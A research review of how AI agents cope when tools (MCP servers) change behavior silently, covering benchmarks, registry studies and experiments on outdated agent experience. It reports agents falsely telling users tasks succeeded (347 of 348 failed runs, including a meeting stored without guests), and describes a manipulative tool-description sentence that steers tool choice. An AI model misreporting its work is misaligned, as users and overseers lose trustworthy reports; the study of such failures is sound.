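Agents may do worse after their tools change even when they are given the new definitions. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model modify 123 MCP servers in rounds, for instance by adding a tool, changing a parameter or rewriting a description. The model was supposed to preserve what the servers could already do. The agents received the updated definitions, and another model graded their work on 201 tasks, using a scale of 1 to 10. After five rounds, GPT-5.4's score for completing the task had fallen from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77.

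In one case, an agent had found all the trains between Beijing and Shanghai with a single call. A revised description then mentioned that callers could look up a station's code with another tool. The agent did so, searched for trains between just two stations, and missed the rest. It paid attention to the new description but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 extra components and tested it on the servers after the fifth round. Its score rose from 6.24 to 6.52 with a planning component, to 6.60 with reflection on its own work, and to 6.71 with memory, which made up for almost half of the lost point. They did not report the same comparison on the original servers, so the components may just have made the agent better in general.

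An agent's memory can also preserve outdated beliefs. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Stay Still*, gave agents records of their work with an earlier version of a shopping service. Most agents made fewer calls but often completed less of the task, because the records described tools that had since changed. Agents without such records also had trouble. After the researchers removed some tools, GPT-5 kept retrying them, and its average number of calls rose from 8.1 to 20.6.

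It helps to revise the memory without throwing it away. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of maintaining a library of skills (written procedures that an agent has learned) while the tools changed over several versions. With DeepSeek-V3.2, agents completed 33.9 percent of tasks with a library that stayed the same, 34.6 percent with one rebuilt for each version, and 36.8 percent with one that a manager program updated piece by piece. The manager records which tools each skill needs and sets the skill aside when one of those tools disappears. A tool that keeps its name but reverses its scale would not trigger this rule. The manager also learns from successful runs, but the benchmark identified these by comparing the final data with a known correct result, which an agent in real use does not have.

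### The first wrong action

One objection to relying on results is that the agent has already acted by the time it sees them. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) argues for checking an action before it runs, because later checks use a lot of resources and can miss the damage. For example, a test passes if it doesn't cover the part of a file that the agent corrupted. The paper gives the example of an instruction to insert text "after line 12". If the file has changed so that the line number is out of date, the edit still goes through, because the instruction includes nothing to compare with the file's contents.

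But the paper assumes that the tool will carry out any approved action as expected. That assumption fails after a silent change. A guard that still uses the old scale would approve a priority of 1, because on that scale it matches what the user appears to want. Checking beforehand helps only if the check uses current information about the tool.

An agent can often get that information without risking the user's work. It can read a few existing tasks to find out how the service numbers them, or create a throwaway task, set its priority, read it back and delete it. If the user wants 200 tasks changed, the agent can change one and read it back before changing the rest. The first change may be wrong, but the agent can correct it within seconds and then get the other 199 right.

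The objection still applies to consequential calls, whose effects are hard or impossible to undo. An agent that checked Postmark's delivery logs after each email could have found the extra recipient that the `postmark-mcp` package added, but only after the first message had reached a stranger. It could then have stopped sending and warned the user, but it could not have recalled that message.

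## How often tools change without their definitions showing it

Suppose a tool changes its behavior ten times in a year. If nine of those changes also alter its definition, publishers who version their definitions and clients that pin them can catch nearly all of them, and testing the tool's behavior adds little. If only three do, a client that pins every definition still misses seven changes, which somebody has to run the tool to find. People who disagree about remedies are therefore partly disagreeing about how often a change in behavior also changes the definition.

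This number is different from a count of standing mismatches, which are disagreements between a tool's definition and its behavior at a single moment. A tool can have a standing mismatch from its first release without ever changing, and it can change without creating one. For example, the task service reversed its priority scale without creating a mismatch, because "Priority level" described both versions equally well. Counts of standing mismatches show how far an agent can trust a current definition, but not how often tools change.

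### Standing mismatches in published tools

Shi and colleagues looked for standing mismatches in 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. They call a tool inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim

Φ_claim is the functionality that the name, schema and description convey, and Φ_act is what the code provides. Ψ_claim and Ψ_act are the tool's disclosed and actual effects on its surroundings, such as saving a file or sending data elsewhere. A tool is inconsistent if it does more or less than its definition describes, or if it has an effect the definition leaves out. One tool in the study was described as converting PDF files locally, but it uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but it placed the order without asking.

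To find such cases, a program collected the code behind each tool, following calls to other functions in the same project up to three levels deep. A language model then compared the code with the definition twice, once to judge whether they were consistent and once to judge whether they were inconsistent, because models tend to go along with the way a question is phrased. When its answers conflicted, the model weighed both sets of reasons in a third prompt and decided. On real tools, the consistency prompt alone found 47 percent of the mismatches, while the inconsistency prompt found all of them but raised a false alarm about a fifth of the time.

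The program flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.93 percent of the total, and 35 percent of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Some tools had no description to compare. The rate was 11.2 percent among the 17,030 tools with a usable definition and code. Researchers then checked 200 flagged tools by hand and found 8 false alarms. They also checked 200 tools that the program had passed and found 5 mismatches.

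The true rate is probably a little higher than the reported 11.2 percent. The program passed most of the tools, so even a small share of misses among them can outnumber the false alarms. Applying the hand check's error rates to the whole set removes about 76 false alarms and adds about 380 missed mismatches, which raises the rate to about 13 percent. That estimate is imprecise because the hand check found only five misses.

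Only some of these mismatches could have caused outdated beliefs. The most common kind, at 35 percent, was a description that promised more than the code did. Perhaps developers had often described features they intended to build. An agent's belief in such a description was wrong from the start rather than outdated. Shi and colleagues examined each server once and did not sort the mismatches by cause, so we cannot tell from their data how many descriptions were once accurate. Their method would probably also fail to flag the reversed priority scale.

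Eight percent of the servers accounted for 60 percent of the mismatches. An agent's risk therefore depends heavily on which servers it uses, and the average is a poor estimate of the risk from any one server.

### Mismatches in simulated tools

Researchers who build tools for their own experiments have no reason to mislead an agent, but their tools' descriptions don't always match what the tools do. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited simulated tools in four benchmarks of agents' tool use. They turned the promises in each tool's visible text into rules. For three of the benchmarks, they used a program to call the tools and compare the stored data before and after each call. They checked the fourth by reading its code.

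In AgentDojo, an agent security benchmark, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data behave differently from how their text describes. The tool for reserving a rental car leaves the end time out of the stored booking but includes it in the success message, so an agent that trusts the message will think the booking is complete. Another tool's text states that a canceled calendar event will no longer appear, but the tools that list events still return it.

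Five is a minimum, because the program misses many faults. It detected only 11 of the 51 that the researchers planted in real benchmark tools. But one in five shouldn't be taken as a typical rate, because AgentDojo is a single benchmark, the audit covered only tools that change data, and the researchers already knew of four of the five mismatches before they ran the program on the full set.

In tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, the description of a tool for adding mobile data states that the phone line must be active. The code that would enforce this rule is commented out, so it never runs. Someone appears to have disabled the check without updating the description, but the audit compared descriptions and code in only one version and did not establish whether the rule had ever been in force.

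The fourth benchmark, MedAgentBench, tests agents on simulated medical records. It tells the agent that each change to a record "executed successfully" but never makes the change. Its developers disclosed this simplification in their paper but not in anything the agent reads. The grading program accepts the success message as evidence, so the benchmark could score a task as a success even though an agent that read the record back would find its change missing. Experiments with such tools can therefore show little about whether agents verify their work.

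### Old calls that a service accepts

A change to a tool causes no error only if the service still accepts the old call. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) measured how often commercial services accept unrecognized arguments.

One example is a service that searches for people by seniority and company size. A search for `vp` with the size written as "51,200" returned 28,417 people. Replacing `vp` with `vice_president` returned no people and no error. Writing the size as "51-200" returned 160,884 people, the same number as leaving the size out, so the service had ignored the size filter.

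The service did not change between these calls, but they show what could happen to an old call after a change. If the vendor replaced `vp` with `vice_president`, an agent that relied on its notes could get an empty list and tell the user there are no vice presidents.

To find such failures automatically, the researchers made a basic call, added an argument with a valid value, and then altered the argument in ways a language model plausibly might, such as using a synonym, another format or a misspelled argument name. If the altered call returned the same results as the basic call, the service had ignored the argument. If it returned nothing although the valid value had returned something, the service had probably failed to recognize the altered argument. The researchers counted either result as a silent failure if the service gave no error.

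Whether an altered call produced an error depended on where the publisher had written the permitted values. When the schema declared a machine-checkable constraint, all 111 altered calls produced an error, excluding those the service interpreted correctly anyway. When only the description stated the constraint, 44 of 61 altered calls failed without an error.

However, 110 of the 111 errors came from Monid, an intermediary through which the researchers reached every vendor. Monid checked each call against the schema and stopped the bad ones before they reached the vendor. This is strong evidence that checking calls against a precise schema works, but it does not show that vendors with precise schemas reject bad calls themselves. A client that contacts a vendor directly may therefore need its own check. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, which benefits from this finding, but they have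 released a record of every call.

The sample was also small, covering 71 arguments from 27 vendors, on services that only read data and cost at most two cents per call. The researchers left out another 42 arguments because even a valid value made no visible difference. Some services may ignore those arguments every time, which would make silent failures more common than 44 of 61.

Li, Guo and colleagues also surveyed 2,501 public API documents, with 721,320 parameters, to see how often publishers leave constraints out of their schemas. Only 15.2 percent of the parameters had any constraint that a machine could check, though many, such as free text, may not need one. In 40.1 percent of the documents, a description stated at least one constraint that was missing from the schema. This figure makes omissions seem more common than they are, because one omission is enough for a document to be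 counted and the average document has nearly 300 parameters. Among individual parameters, the permitted values appeared only in the description in 0.3 percent of cases, a format in 1.6 percent and a numerical limit in 0.5 percent.

Descriptions written by hand for agents may more often be the only place a parameter's permitted values appear. On Monid, this was true of 2.4 percent of parameters, eight times the share in the public documents. The researchers suspect that many public documents come from programs that copy the list of values straight from the code.

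In a smaller test relevant to renamed fields, the researchers sent five services an argument that was not in their schemas. One rejected it, and the other four ignored it and returned normal results. The calendar service that ignores the old `attendees` field is therefore a realistic example.

These results support putting constraints in the schema. One search field accepted eighteen values, but its description gave only one as an example, and twelve models failed to choose a valid value in any of 88 attempts. After the researchers listed the values in the schema, none of 89 attempts failed. But a list of values would not catch the reversed priority scale, because the old value is still valid.

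### Behavior over eleven weeks

The most direct evidence of change comes from a census by Chen and colleagues, who developed ProbeID. They installed 16 published MCP servers at fixed versions and recorded how 59 tools responded to test calls. Over the next eleven weeks, they repeated the calls eleven times. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although every server kept its version number.

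The reasons for the seven changes matter more than the total:

| Tools | What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
| One tool that recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation | The recommendations, completely different by day 55 | The documentation service behind it, for an unknown reason |
| Three tools on servers that the researchers had reinstalled | The wording of error messages about invalid arguments | A library that the servers' version numbers did not fix |

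The figure of 7 in 59 counts changed responses, none of which is a confirmed silent change in what a tool does. The weather tools did the same job with new data. The new error messages appeared only after a call had failed. The recommendation tool may have started choosing pages differently, or the pages themselves may have changed.

Finding no changes in a sample of this size does not show that such changes are rare. If 5 percent of all tools changed their semantics within eleven weeks, a random sample of 59 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The census was not a random sample, and its design left out some of the most likely cases. It kept versions fixed, which excluded every ordinary update, and it tested only tools that read data, so it left out any tool that sets a priority or creates a meeting. At least ten of the tools also returned an error on every test call, so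 their responses could have stayed the same even if their normal behavior had changed.

The census also shows why someone has to interpret each difference. The raw count was ten tools, but three of the changes came from the test setup. In one case, a tool listed an extra folder because of a renaming on the researchers' computer. The reinstalled servers, however, are a real warning for anyone who relies on pinning. A server's version number need not fix the version of every library it uses, so two installations of the same version can behave differently.

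### What the registry records

There is far more data on the official MCP registry, but its entries do not include tool definitions. An entry gives a server's name, a description of at most 100 characters, and the packages to install or the web addresses to contact. Researchers can therefore track how publishers describe their servers, but not how they describe each tool to models.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry from the 89 days ending on July 28, 2026. Three quarters of the servers had no changes to their entries, while the most active 5 percent accounted for 61 percent of the changes. Within 30 days, 11.9 percent of entries changed in some way, but the description changed in only 3.3 percent.

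Extrapolating from the daily rate of change, a common shortcut, would have greatly overestimated the share of servers that changed over 30 days. On a typical day, 1.47 percent of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on a random set of servers, the share that had changed after 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 36 percent. The measured share was a third of that because the same servers kept changing. Estimates of how long a tool test stays valid could be wrong for the same reason if they rely on a daily rate.

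Although changes are so concentrated, Bharti found that rechecking only the servers that have changed most in the past works poorly for descriptions. Rechecking the top 5 percent would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had any earlier description changes to rank. About half of the servers that changed were new and had no history. Bharti recommends comparing a hash of every description and rechecking the whole registry at regular intervals. Customers cannot use hashes to detect changes in a hosted tool's behavior, because they do not have its code.

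A second study appears to show much more change. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers the full version history of the registry's 21,643 servers as of August 2026. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, packages or addresses, and 40.6 percent had done so "silently".

Most of the difference from Bharti's figures comes from the choice of servers. The 4,547 servers that changed are 51 percent of those with several versions but only 21 percent of the whole registry. Kraishan also defines "silent" differently, counting any change to the description or destination that leaves package names and other identifiers the same. This includes rewritten descriptions, which any client that kept the old text could detect. But in a silent change to tool semantics, a client has no new text to compare.

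The most worrying changes in Kraishan's data came from 370 servers that kept their names but moved a web address to a different host. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine. A new host could run different code behind the same tools, but nothing in the registry would show whether it did.

Bharti and Ameur et al. both note that their studies don't detect changes in a tool's behavior that leave its definition unchanged. The three quarters of servers that Bharti counts as stable would include any server whose tools changed while its description stayed the same. Ameur et al. examined the tools more directly by comparing schemas across 604 releases for SchemaCaps, but they did not test whether tools with unchanged schemas still behaved the same way.

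### Evidence from software libraries

Researchers have studied hidden changes for longer in software libraries (packages of code that other programs use) than in agents' tools. Each library function has a signature that gives its name and arguments, much like a tool's schema. A behavioral breaking change leaves the signature the same but breaks programs that rely on the old behavior. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) describes one in a function called `getTokenList`. The function used to return a copy of a list, but after an update, a program that edited the returned list also changed the library's own data.

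*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of breaking changes. It cites one classification in which 1,034 of 1,519 breaking changes on the JavaScript registry npm, or 68.1 percent, were behavioral. If tools resembled these libraries, a client that compared only schemas would miss about two thirds of breaking changes.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. According to *Who Broke Me?* (2026), the npm changes were ones that the maintainers had marked as breaking, so the count leaves out behavioral changes that nobody noticed or announced. Including them would raise the share. The estimate could also be too high, because a tool's definition has a plain-language description as well as a schema. A publisher who knows that a change is breaking can mention it in the description, and a client that pins the whole definition would then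 catch it.

Another study in the review found almost the opposite for Python libraries, where removals of functions and other elements made up 96.4 percent of breaking changes. A caller usually notices a removal at once, because the call fails. The two studies probably differ largely because of how researchers count. A program can compare the signatures in two versions, but somebody has to read or run the code to find a behavioral change. Of the 21 studies in the review that covered kinds of breaking change, 18 included changes to signatures and only 9 included changes to behavior.

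A caller can notice some behavioral changes because they produce new errors. In a study of 296 behavioral changes in Java libraries, 55 percent altered the returned value, 35 percent altered which errors a function raised, and the remaining 10 percent altered stored data or side effects. Changes that simple tests could not detect made up 36 percent of the total but caused 60 of the 112 bugs traced to behavioral changes.

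Some of these changes are improvements. The machine-learning library Scikit-Learn changed the default for one setting, which raised a model's accuracy in one example from 0.05 to 0.82 without any change to the call. Most users would welcome this change, but a program that depended on the old results would still break. A tool's definition would show such a change only if the publisher had listed the default there.

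Library studies also don't show how often an agent will encounter a change, because they mostly report the share of breaking changes that were behavioral, not how many occurred per month. Programmers can also keep an old version of a library until they have time to test the new one, whereas the operator of a hosted tool can replace it for everyone at once.

### The rate that nobody has measured

To settle how much pinning can catch, a study has to compare both the definitions and the behavior of the same tools over time. None of the studies of agents' tools does all of this:

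| Study | Tool definitions | Tool behavior | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | From the code | No |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | Yes | From test calls | No |
| Chen and colleagues (ProbeID) | Version numbers only | From test calls | Eleven weeks |
| Bharti | No | No | 89 days |
| Kraishan | No | No | Up to eleven months |
| Ameur and colleagues | Yes | No | 21 months |

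After some updates, an old call still succeeds but does something different. Pinning misses these updates when the tool's definition stays the same, and nobody has measured what share of them it misses. The number of such hidden changes per tool per month is also unknown. Knowing it would help to decide how often a tool needs testing.

For servers with public code, researchers could measure how often tools change while their definitions stay the same by running consecutive releases side by side. They would save every tool's full definition from both releases and send both the same calls, each time starting from a fresh copy of the data. The calls should include writes followed by reads of the same data. Calls recorded from real agents would be better than random ones because they contain the usage patterns that a change would break. *Who Broke Me?* describes a similar method for software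 libraries. Its program, GILESI, records every call to a library while other projects run their tests, then compares the results across versions.

Hosted tools need a different method, because customers cannot run the old version again. Researchers would have to open test accounts, fill them with their own data, and save each tool's definition and responses every week. Because they would control the data, they could tell whether the tool or its content had changed, which was difficult with the weather tools. Someone would still have to judge whether each remaining difference changes what a call means.

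The study would need to be larger than ProbeID's census. If 1 percent of updates hid a change, a random sample of 300 updates would contain at least one about 95 percent of the time. A precise estimate of the rate would take a few thousand updates. Kraishan found 69,027 tool definitions in the code of 4,238 public projects, so there are enough tools to study. The measured rate would still be a minimum, because test calls can miss a change.

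## Whether agents act on the current definition or on what they remember

Even if a publisher updates a tool's definition on the day the tool changes, and the client shows the model the new text before its next call, the agent may still call the tool the old way. If agents often do this, accurate definitions prevent fewer errors than their supporters hope.

Research on how models treat the definitions they are given seems contradictory at first. One extra sentence in a tool's description can determine which of two tools a model calls. Yet models have also kept using functions in their usual sense when the line above had just redefined them.

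### Choosing a tool and using it correctly

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how tool descriptions affect which tool a model chooses. For tasks that needed one tool, they offered the model two copies that differed only in their descriptions. One description ended with an extra sentence containing the claim that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and an instruction to call it "whenever possible". The researchers ran every task with the tools in both orders because models tend to pick whichever comes first. GPT-4.1 used the copy with the extra sentence correctly in 78.3 percent of cases and the plain copy in 10.5 percent. With six edits combined, the ratio between the two rose to about 12 to 1. The extra sentence increased use of the tool in all ten models tested.

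In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) tested whether models follow a change in what a function name means. In Python, the line `len, print = print, len` swaps the names of two built-in functions, so that `print` measures length and `len` prints. The researchers put a swap like this above each of 1,000 functions from public code and prepared two versions of each function, one that followed the swap and one that ignored it.

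Every model whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the wrong version a higher probability every time. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models generally favored it more strongly. The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked them to pick the correct one. Random guessing would have been right half the time, but Anthropic's Claude models were right in 10 to 18 percent of cases and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4 percent.

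The two findings are compatible. A model choosing between identical tools has no reason to prefer either, so one sentence can change its choice. The sentence that swaps `len` and `print` has to overcome what the model has learned from ordinary Python code. An agent with an outdated belief is in the same situation as the model in the `len` and `print` case, because its memory contradicts the current text.

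### Later tests of swapped meanings

Newer models do much better on swapped meanings, at least in short programs. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models a small programming language with formal rules for every symbol. In one version, familiar operators traded meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. In another, unfamiliar symbols replaced the operators. The models had to work out the final values of a program's variables. These are some of the results for short programs written by people, with one of the two notations used for the rules:

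| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to reason step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |

QwQ 32B could apply new rules to symbols it had rarely encountered, but almost never to a plus sign that meant minus, so its difficulty came mostly from the conflict with what it had learned. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcame this conflict in short programs but not in long ones. On machine-generated programs with a median length of almost 800 lines, its score fell from 69 percent with the usual meanings to 39 percent with swapped ones, and to 26 percent with the other notation.

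A follow-up by an overlapping team found a smaller effect. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open-weight models whether a program would run or break one of the rules. On short programs, swapped operators lowered accuracy by a median of 19 points and unfamiliar symbols by 32. The swap probably mattered less here because most of the errors in the test, such as a `break` outside a loop, did not involve the swapped operators.

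*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) reports that redefining ordinary words strongly changed a model's predictions, but a single later sentence could weaken or reverse the effect.

The 2023 result therefore no longer describes the best models on short tasks. But in all these tests, the model had learned the old meaning in training and had never used the tool itself. An agent that has worked with a service also has a record of its own successful calls.

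### Giving agents outdated experience

Xu and colleagues tested how such a record affects an agent. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differ in one detail, such as the name of a field or the direction of a priority scale. The tool definitions always match the running version. Each service also has tools for reading the stored data and a search tool that returns the current documentation.

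The agent first completes an earlier task with the live service, then receives a similar final task as the next message in the same conversation. If it fails the earlier task, the researchers discard the attempt and repeat it, up to ten times, so the agent's experience always includes a call that worked. They compare three conditions:

- Agents with valid experience did the earlier task on the version that the final task uses.
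- Agents with outdated experience did it on the other version.
- Agents with no experience skipped the earlier task.

The final tasks are the same in all three conditions, and each change is tested in both directions. So if agents with outdated experience do worse than agents with valid experience, the cause can only be the version they learned on.

The researchers also varied how complete the documentation was. Complete documentation explains what every value means. Incomplete documentation gives only the range, for example that a priority is a whole number from 1 to 4. When the documentation is incomplete, the user's earlier request explains the meaning ("For this service, priority 4 is the highest and 1 is the lowest"), but the final request does not.

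A program then checks whether the stored data match the final request. It also records whether the agent searched the documentation before its first write, whether that write used the old form, whether the agent read the result back, and how many times it called the model. The six models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. They produced 12,624 runs, of which the researchers excluded 136, mostly because the agent never completed the earlier task.

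### A meeting without guests

In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled a meeting for Frank and Paul by listing them under `attendees`, the correct field at the time. After the service renamed the field to `guests`, the user asked for a one-hour "Security Review" with Grace and Erin.

The current definition listed four fields: `title`, `start_time`, `duration_minutes` and `guests`. The agent wrote `attendees` instead of `guests`. The service ignored the unknown field, stored a meeting without participants and returned a response marking the request as accepted. The agent then told the user that it had scheduled the event. In a run with the same model, request and definition but no earlier task, the agent used `guests` and the meeting was correct.

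The same pattern appeared across the experiment:

| Documentation | What changed | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Meaning of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | Meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Complete | Field or value, shown only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete | Field or value, shown in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |

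With incomplete documentation, experience helped agents a great deal while it was valid and harmed them once it was outdated. Agents without experience often guessed the meaning of a number from common conventions. Each change was tested in both directions, so a convention matched the service about half the time. Agents with outdated experience used the old meaning in every first write, so all of those writes were wrong. The gap between 63 and 23 percent therefore depends partly on the test design. Agents without experience would do better with a service that follows common conventions and worse with one that breaks them.

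The researchers registered predictions in advance for most of the tests with complete documentation, and every prediction of a difference held. They did not register any for the tests with incomplete documentation. But success also dropped sharply with complete documentation, where the agent could have found the answer with one search.

Agents with outdated experience did better when the change appeared in the tool definition, but they still failed about half the time. Their first write repeated the old form in 69 percent of runs when the definition showed the change, compared with 99 percent when only the documentation did. Agents rarely told the user that they had failed. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a report that the task was done.

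One change that did no harm was to the default recipients of a reply in the mail client. Agents with outdated experience succeeded every time because they always specified the recipients. Writing out optional arguments thus protects an agent from a changed default.

### Why experienced agents stop checking

Agents without experience searched the documentation in every run when it was the only place that showed the field names, and in 70 percent of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, searched it in at most 6 percent of runs.

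What agents wrote before their first call shows the same difference. With complete documentation, 69 percent of agents without experience said they planned to check it, compared with 9 percent of agents with outdated experience. The latter often referred to the earlier task instead. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noticed that the schema no longer listed `duration_minutes` but kept the field: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

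Agents often repeated the old form without having read the old documentation. In most of the earlier tasks with a renamed field or a new structure, they had looked nothing up, so the conversation contained only the old definition and their own call. They still repeated the old field in 61 percent of the final tasks that followed. Xu and colleagues don't claim to know why a successful call has this effect, but their results fit earlier evidence that agents imitate records of similar tasks.

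Some runs recovered by reading the result back. When the tool definition showed the current fields and values, or when only a number's meaning had changed, 97 runs with outdated experience wrote the old form and then read the stored data, and 94 of them corrected the error. Another 184 wrote the old form without reading anything back, and 183 of them failed.

### Memory files, retrieved notes and skills

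Many agents carry notes from one session to the next instead of keeping the whole conversation. To test whether notes cause the same problem, Xu and colleagues wrote later requests that depended on information from an earlier task. For example, a user might call two people "my review panel" in the earlier request and later ask for a meeting with the panel. Without the earlier task, agents succeeded in at most 10 percent of cases, so an agent that ignored its memory would usually have failed too.

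| Where the agent kept its experience | Success, valid | Success, outdated | Searched documentation first, outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% | 2% |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 24% |
| The three best-matching memory entries | 96% | 76% | 34% |
| Saved script with a note | 91% | 61% | 27% |

The agents remembered the user's information well. At least 95 percent of their first writes contained the right people or other content, even when the agents put it in a field that no longer existed. Notes did less harm than the full conversation, perhaps because agents with notes searched the documentation more often. Saved scripts did more harm than plain notes, and 92 percent of the notes written alongside scripts recorded the old field or value.

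More practice made agents with outdated experience less reliable. Their success rate fell from 46 percent after one earlier task to 33 percent after three and 26 percent after ten. Agents with valid experience succeeded at least 97 percent of the time. After ten tasks, no agent searched the documentation before its first write. Agents that have used a tool longest without a problem may therefore be most at risk from a silent change.

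### What each remedy achieved and cost

Xu and colleagues then tried to make agents with outdated experience doubt that experience. The table shows the share of successful runs and the average number of model calls an agent made for the final task. For comparison, agents with valid experience always succeeded, averaging 2.9 calls with complete documentation and 3.1 with incomplete documentation.

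| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | not tested | |
| Documentation in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 | not tested | |
| Documentation in the tool description | 55% | 3.6 | not tested | |
| Documentation in the task message | 99% | 2.9 | not tested | |
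| System prompt: read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 | not tested | |
| Task message: read the documentation | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| Instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Every write returns the stored object | 79% | 4.6 | not tested | |

The update notice included the date of the change and an instruction to consult the documentation, but not the change itself. This may explain why it helped so little, while the disclosures that Singh and colleagues tested recovered about 70 percent of lost success. Those disclosures were in the task's instructions and specified the exact change. A publisher who writes "4 is now the highest priority" should help agents more than one who writes "version 2.3", though where the text appears also matters.

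The same documentation raised success to 99 percent when placed in the task message, but only to about 55 percent in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) or the tool description. Publishers control the description but not the user's message, so they can't put the documentation where it helped most. A client can add it to each request, which took no extra model calls in the experiment but makes every request longer. Adding the documentation next to a memory file shrank the gap in success between valid and outdated experience from 27 to 10 points. The gap was 20 points when the memory file recorded only the service's version.

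An instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation made the problem worse. Agents followed it in 98 percent of the earlier tasks but only 4 percent of the final ones. By then the conversation contained the old documentation as well as the old call, which probably made another search seem unnecessary. When the same instruction was in the final task message, every agent searched. When nothing had changed and the agents' experience was still valid, it raised the average number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of text the model had to process by 40 percent.

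Telling agents to read the documentation helps little if the documentation lacks the answer. When it was incomplete, every agent told to read it did so, but success rose only from 23 to 25 percent. Reading the result back was the only remedy tested that helped much in that case, but it took more than three times as many model calls as when the agents' experience was still valid. Agents still wrote the old value first, then had to find the right one by trial because nothing explained the new scale. They could do this because the services return stored data in plain words, such as "Highest".

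A publisher can also have every write return the stored object, so the agent sees the result without asking for it. When the experience was valid, this added no model calls. But in 59 of the 77 runs that still failed, the agent received an object that showed the error and did not write again.

These results suggest that putting information where the agent will use it works better than just making it available. They also support using named values and informative replies, which a publisher can provide without knowing what an agent remembers. Xu and colleagues suggest that rejecting unknown fields would help too, but they did not test this.

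### Histories written by researchers

Studies of agents' memory often use a history that the researchers wrote, which is cheaper and easier to control than having each agent do an earlier task. Xu and colleagues found that using a prewritten history can hide most of the failure.

The researchers wrote an earlier task for the agent's history, in which the agent makes a correct call, reads the stored data back and confirms the result. Agents with this history succeeded in 88 percent of final tasks after a tool changed, compared with 46 percent when the history contained their own earlier task. They copied the checking as well as the call, and 84 percent read back their first write, compared with 30 percent with their own history. When the researchers removed the read-back from the written history, the read-back rate fell to 17 percent and success to 58 percent.

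A careful researcher would naturally write a history in which the agent checks its work. But the agents in the experiment often did not do this, so an evaluation based on such a history measures how well an agent imitates good habits it may not have. This imitation might be useful in practice, and a client could use the agent's memory to store examples that include a read-back, though the experiment tested such examples only in the conversation.

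### How far the results reach

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the results with incomplete documentation:

| Model | No experience | Outdated experience | Read back unprompted, outdated | Outdated, told to read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 93% | 100% | 96% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 85% | 40% | 55% | 82% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 43% | 2% | 20% | 21% |
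| MiniMax-M3 | 52% | 1% | 1% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Inkling | 50% | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The average of 23 percent comes almost entirely from two models. Qwen3.8-Flash made the same first mistake as the others, but it read back every write and usually corrected the mistake. Four models almost never recovered on their own. Muse-Glimmer-30B did poorly even when told to read back its writes, so the instruction does not guarantee that a model will correct its mistake.

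The services were small and artificial, with a single change in each. Real updates often change several things at once, and some of those changes cause errors that would warn an agent. The final task also closely resembled the earlier one, which made copying easy. But the documentation was always up to date and could be found with one search, which isn't true of many real services.

All six models ran in the same simple loop, with at most 16 model calls per task and no separate planning or checking step. The results for reading back suggest that a commercial agent that verifies every write would probably do better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that successful experience can stop an agent from checking, but it does not measure how often agents in everyday use fail for this reason.

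### Holding on after visible failures

In two other tests from 2026, agents kept acting on old expectations even though the tools' replies showed that something had changed. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, such as `fn_fc40`, and the agents had to try the tools to find out what they did. In one condition, seven of the names were swapped between functions from one task to the next. Calling one of these names still ran a function, but the error message or the fields in the reply could reveal that it was a different one.

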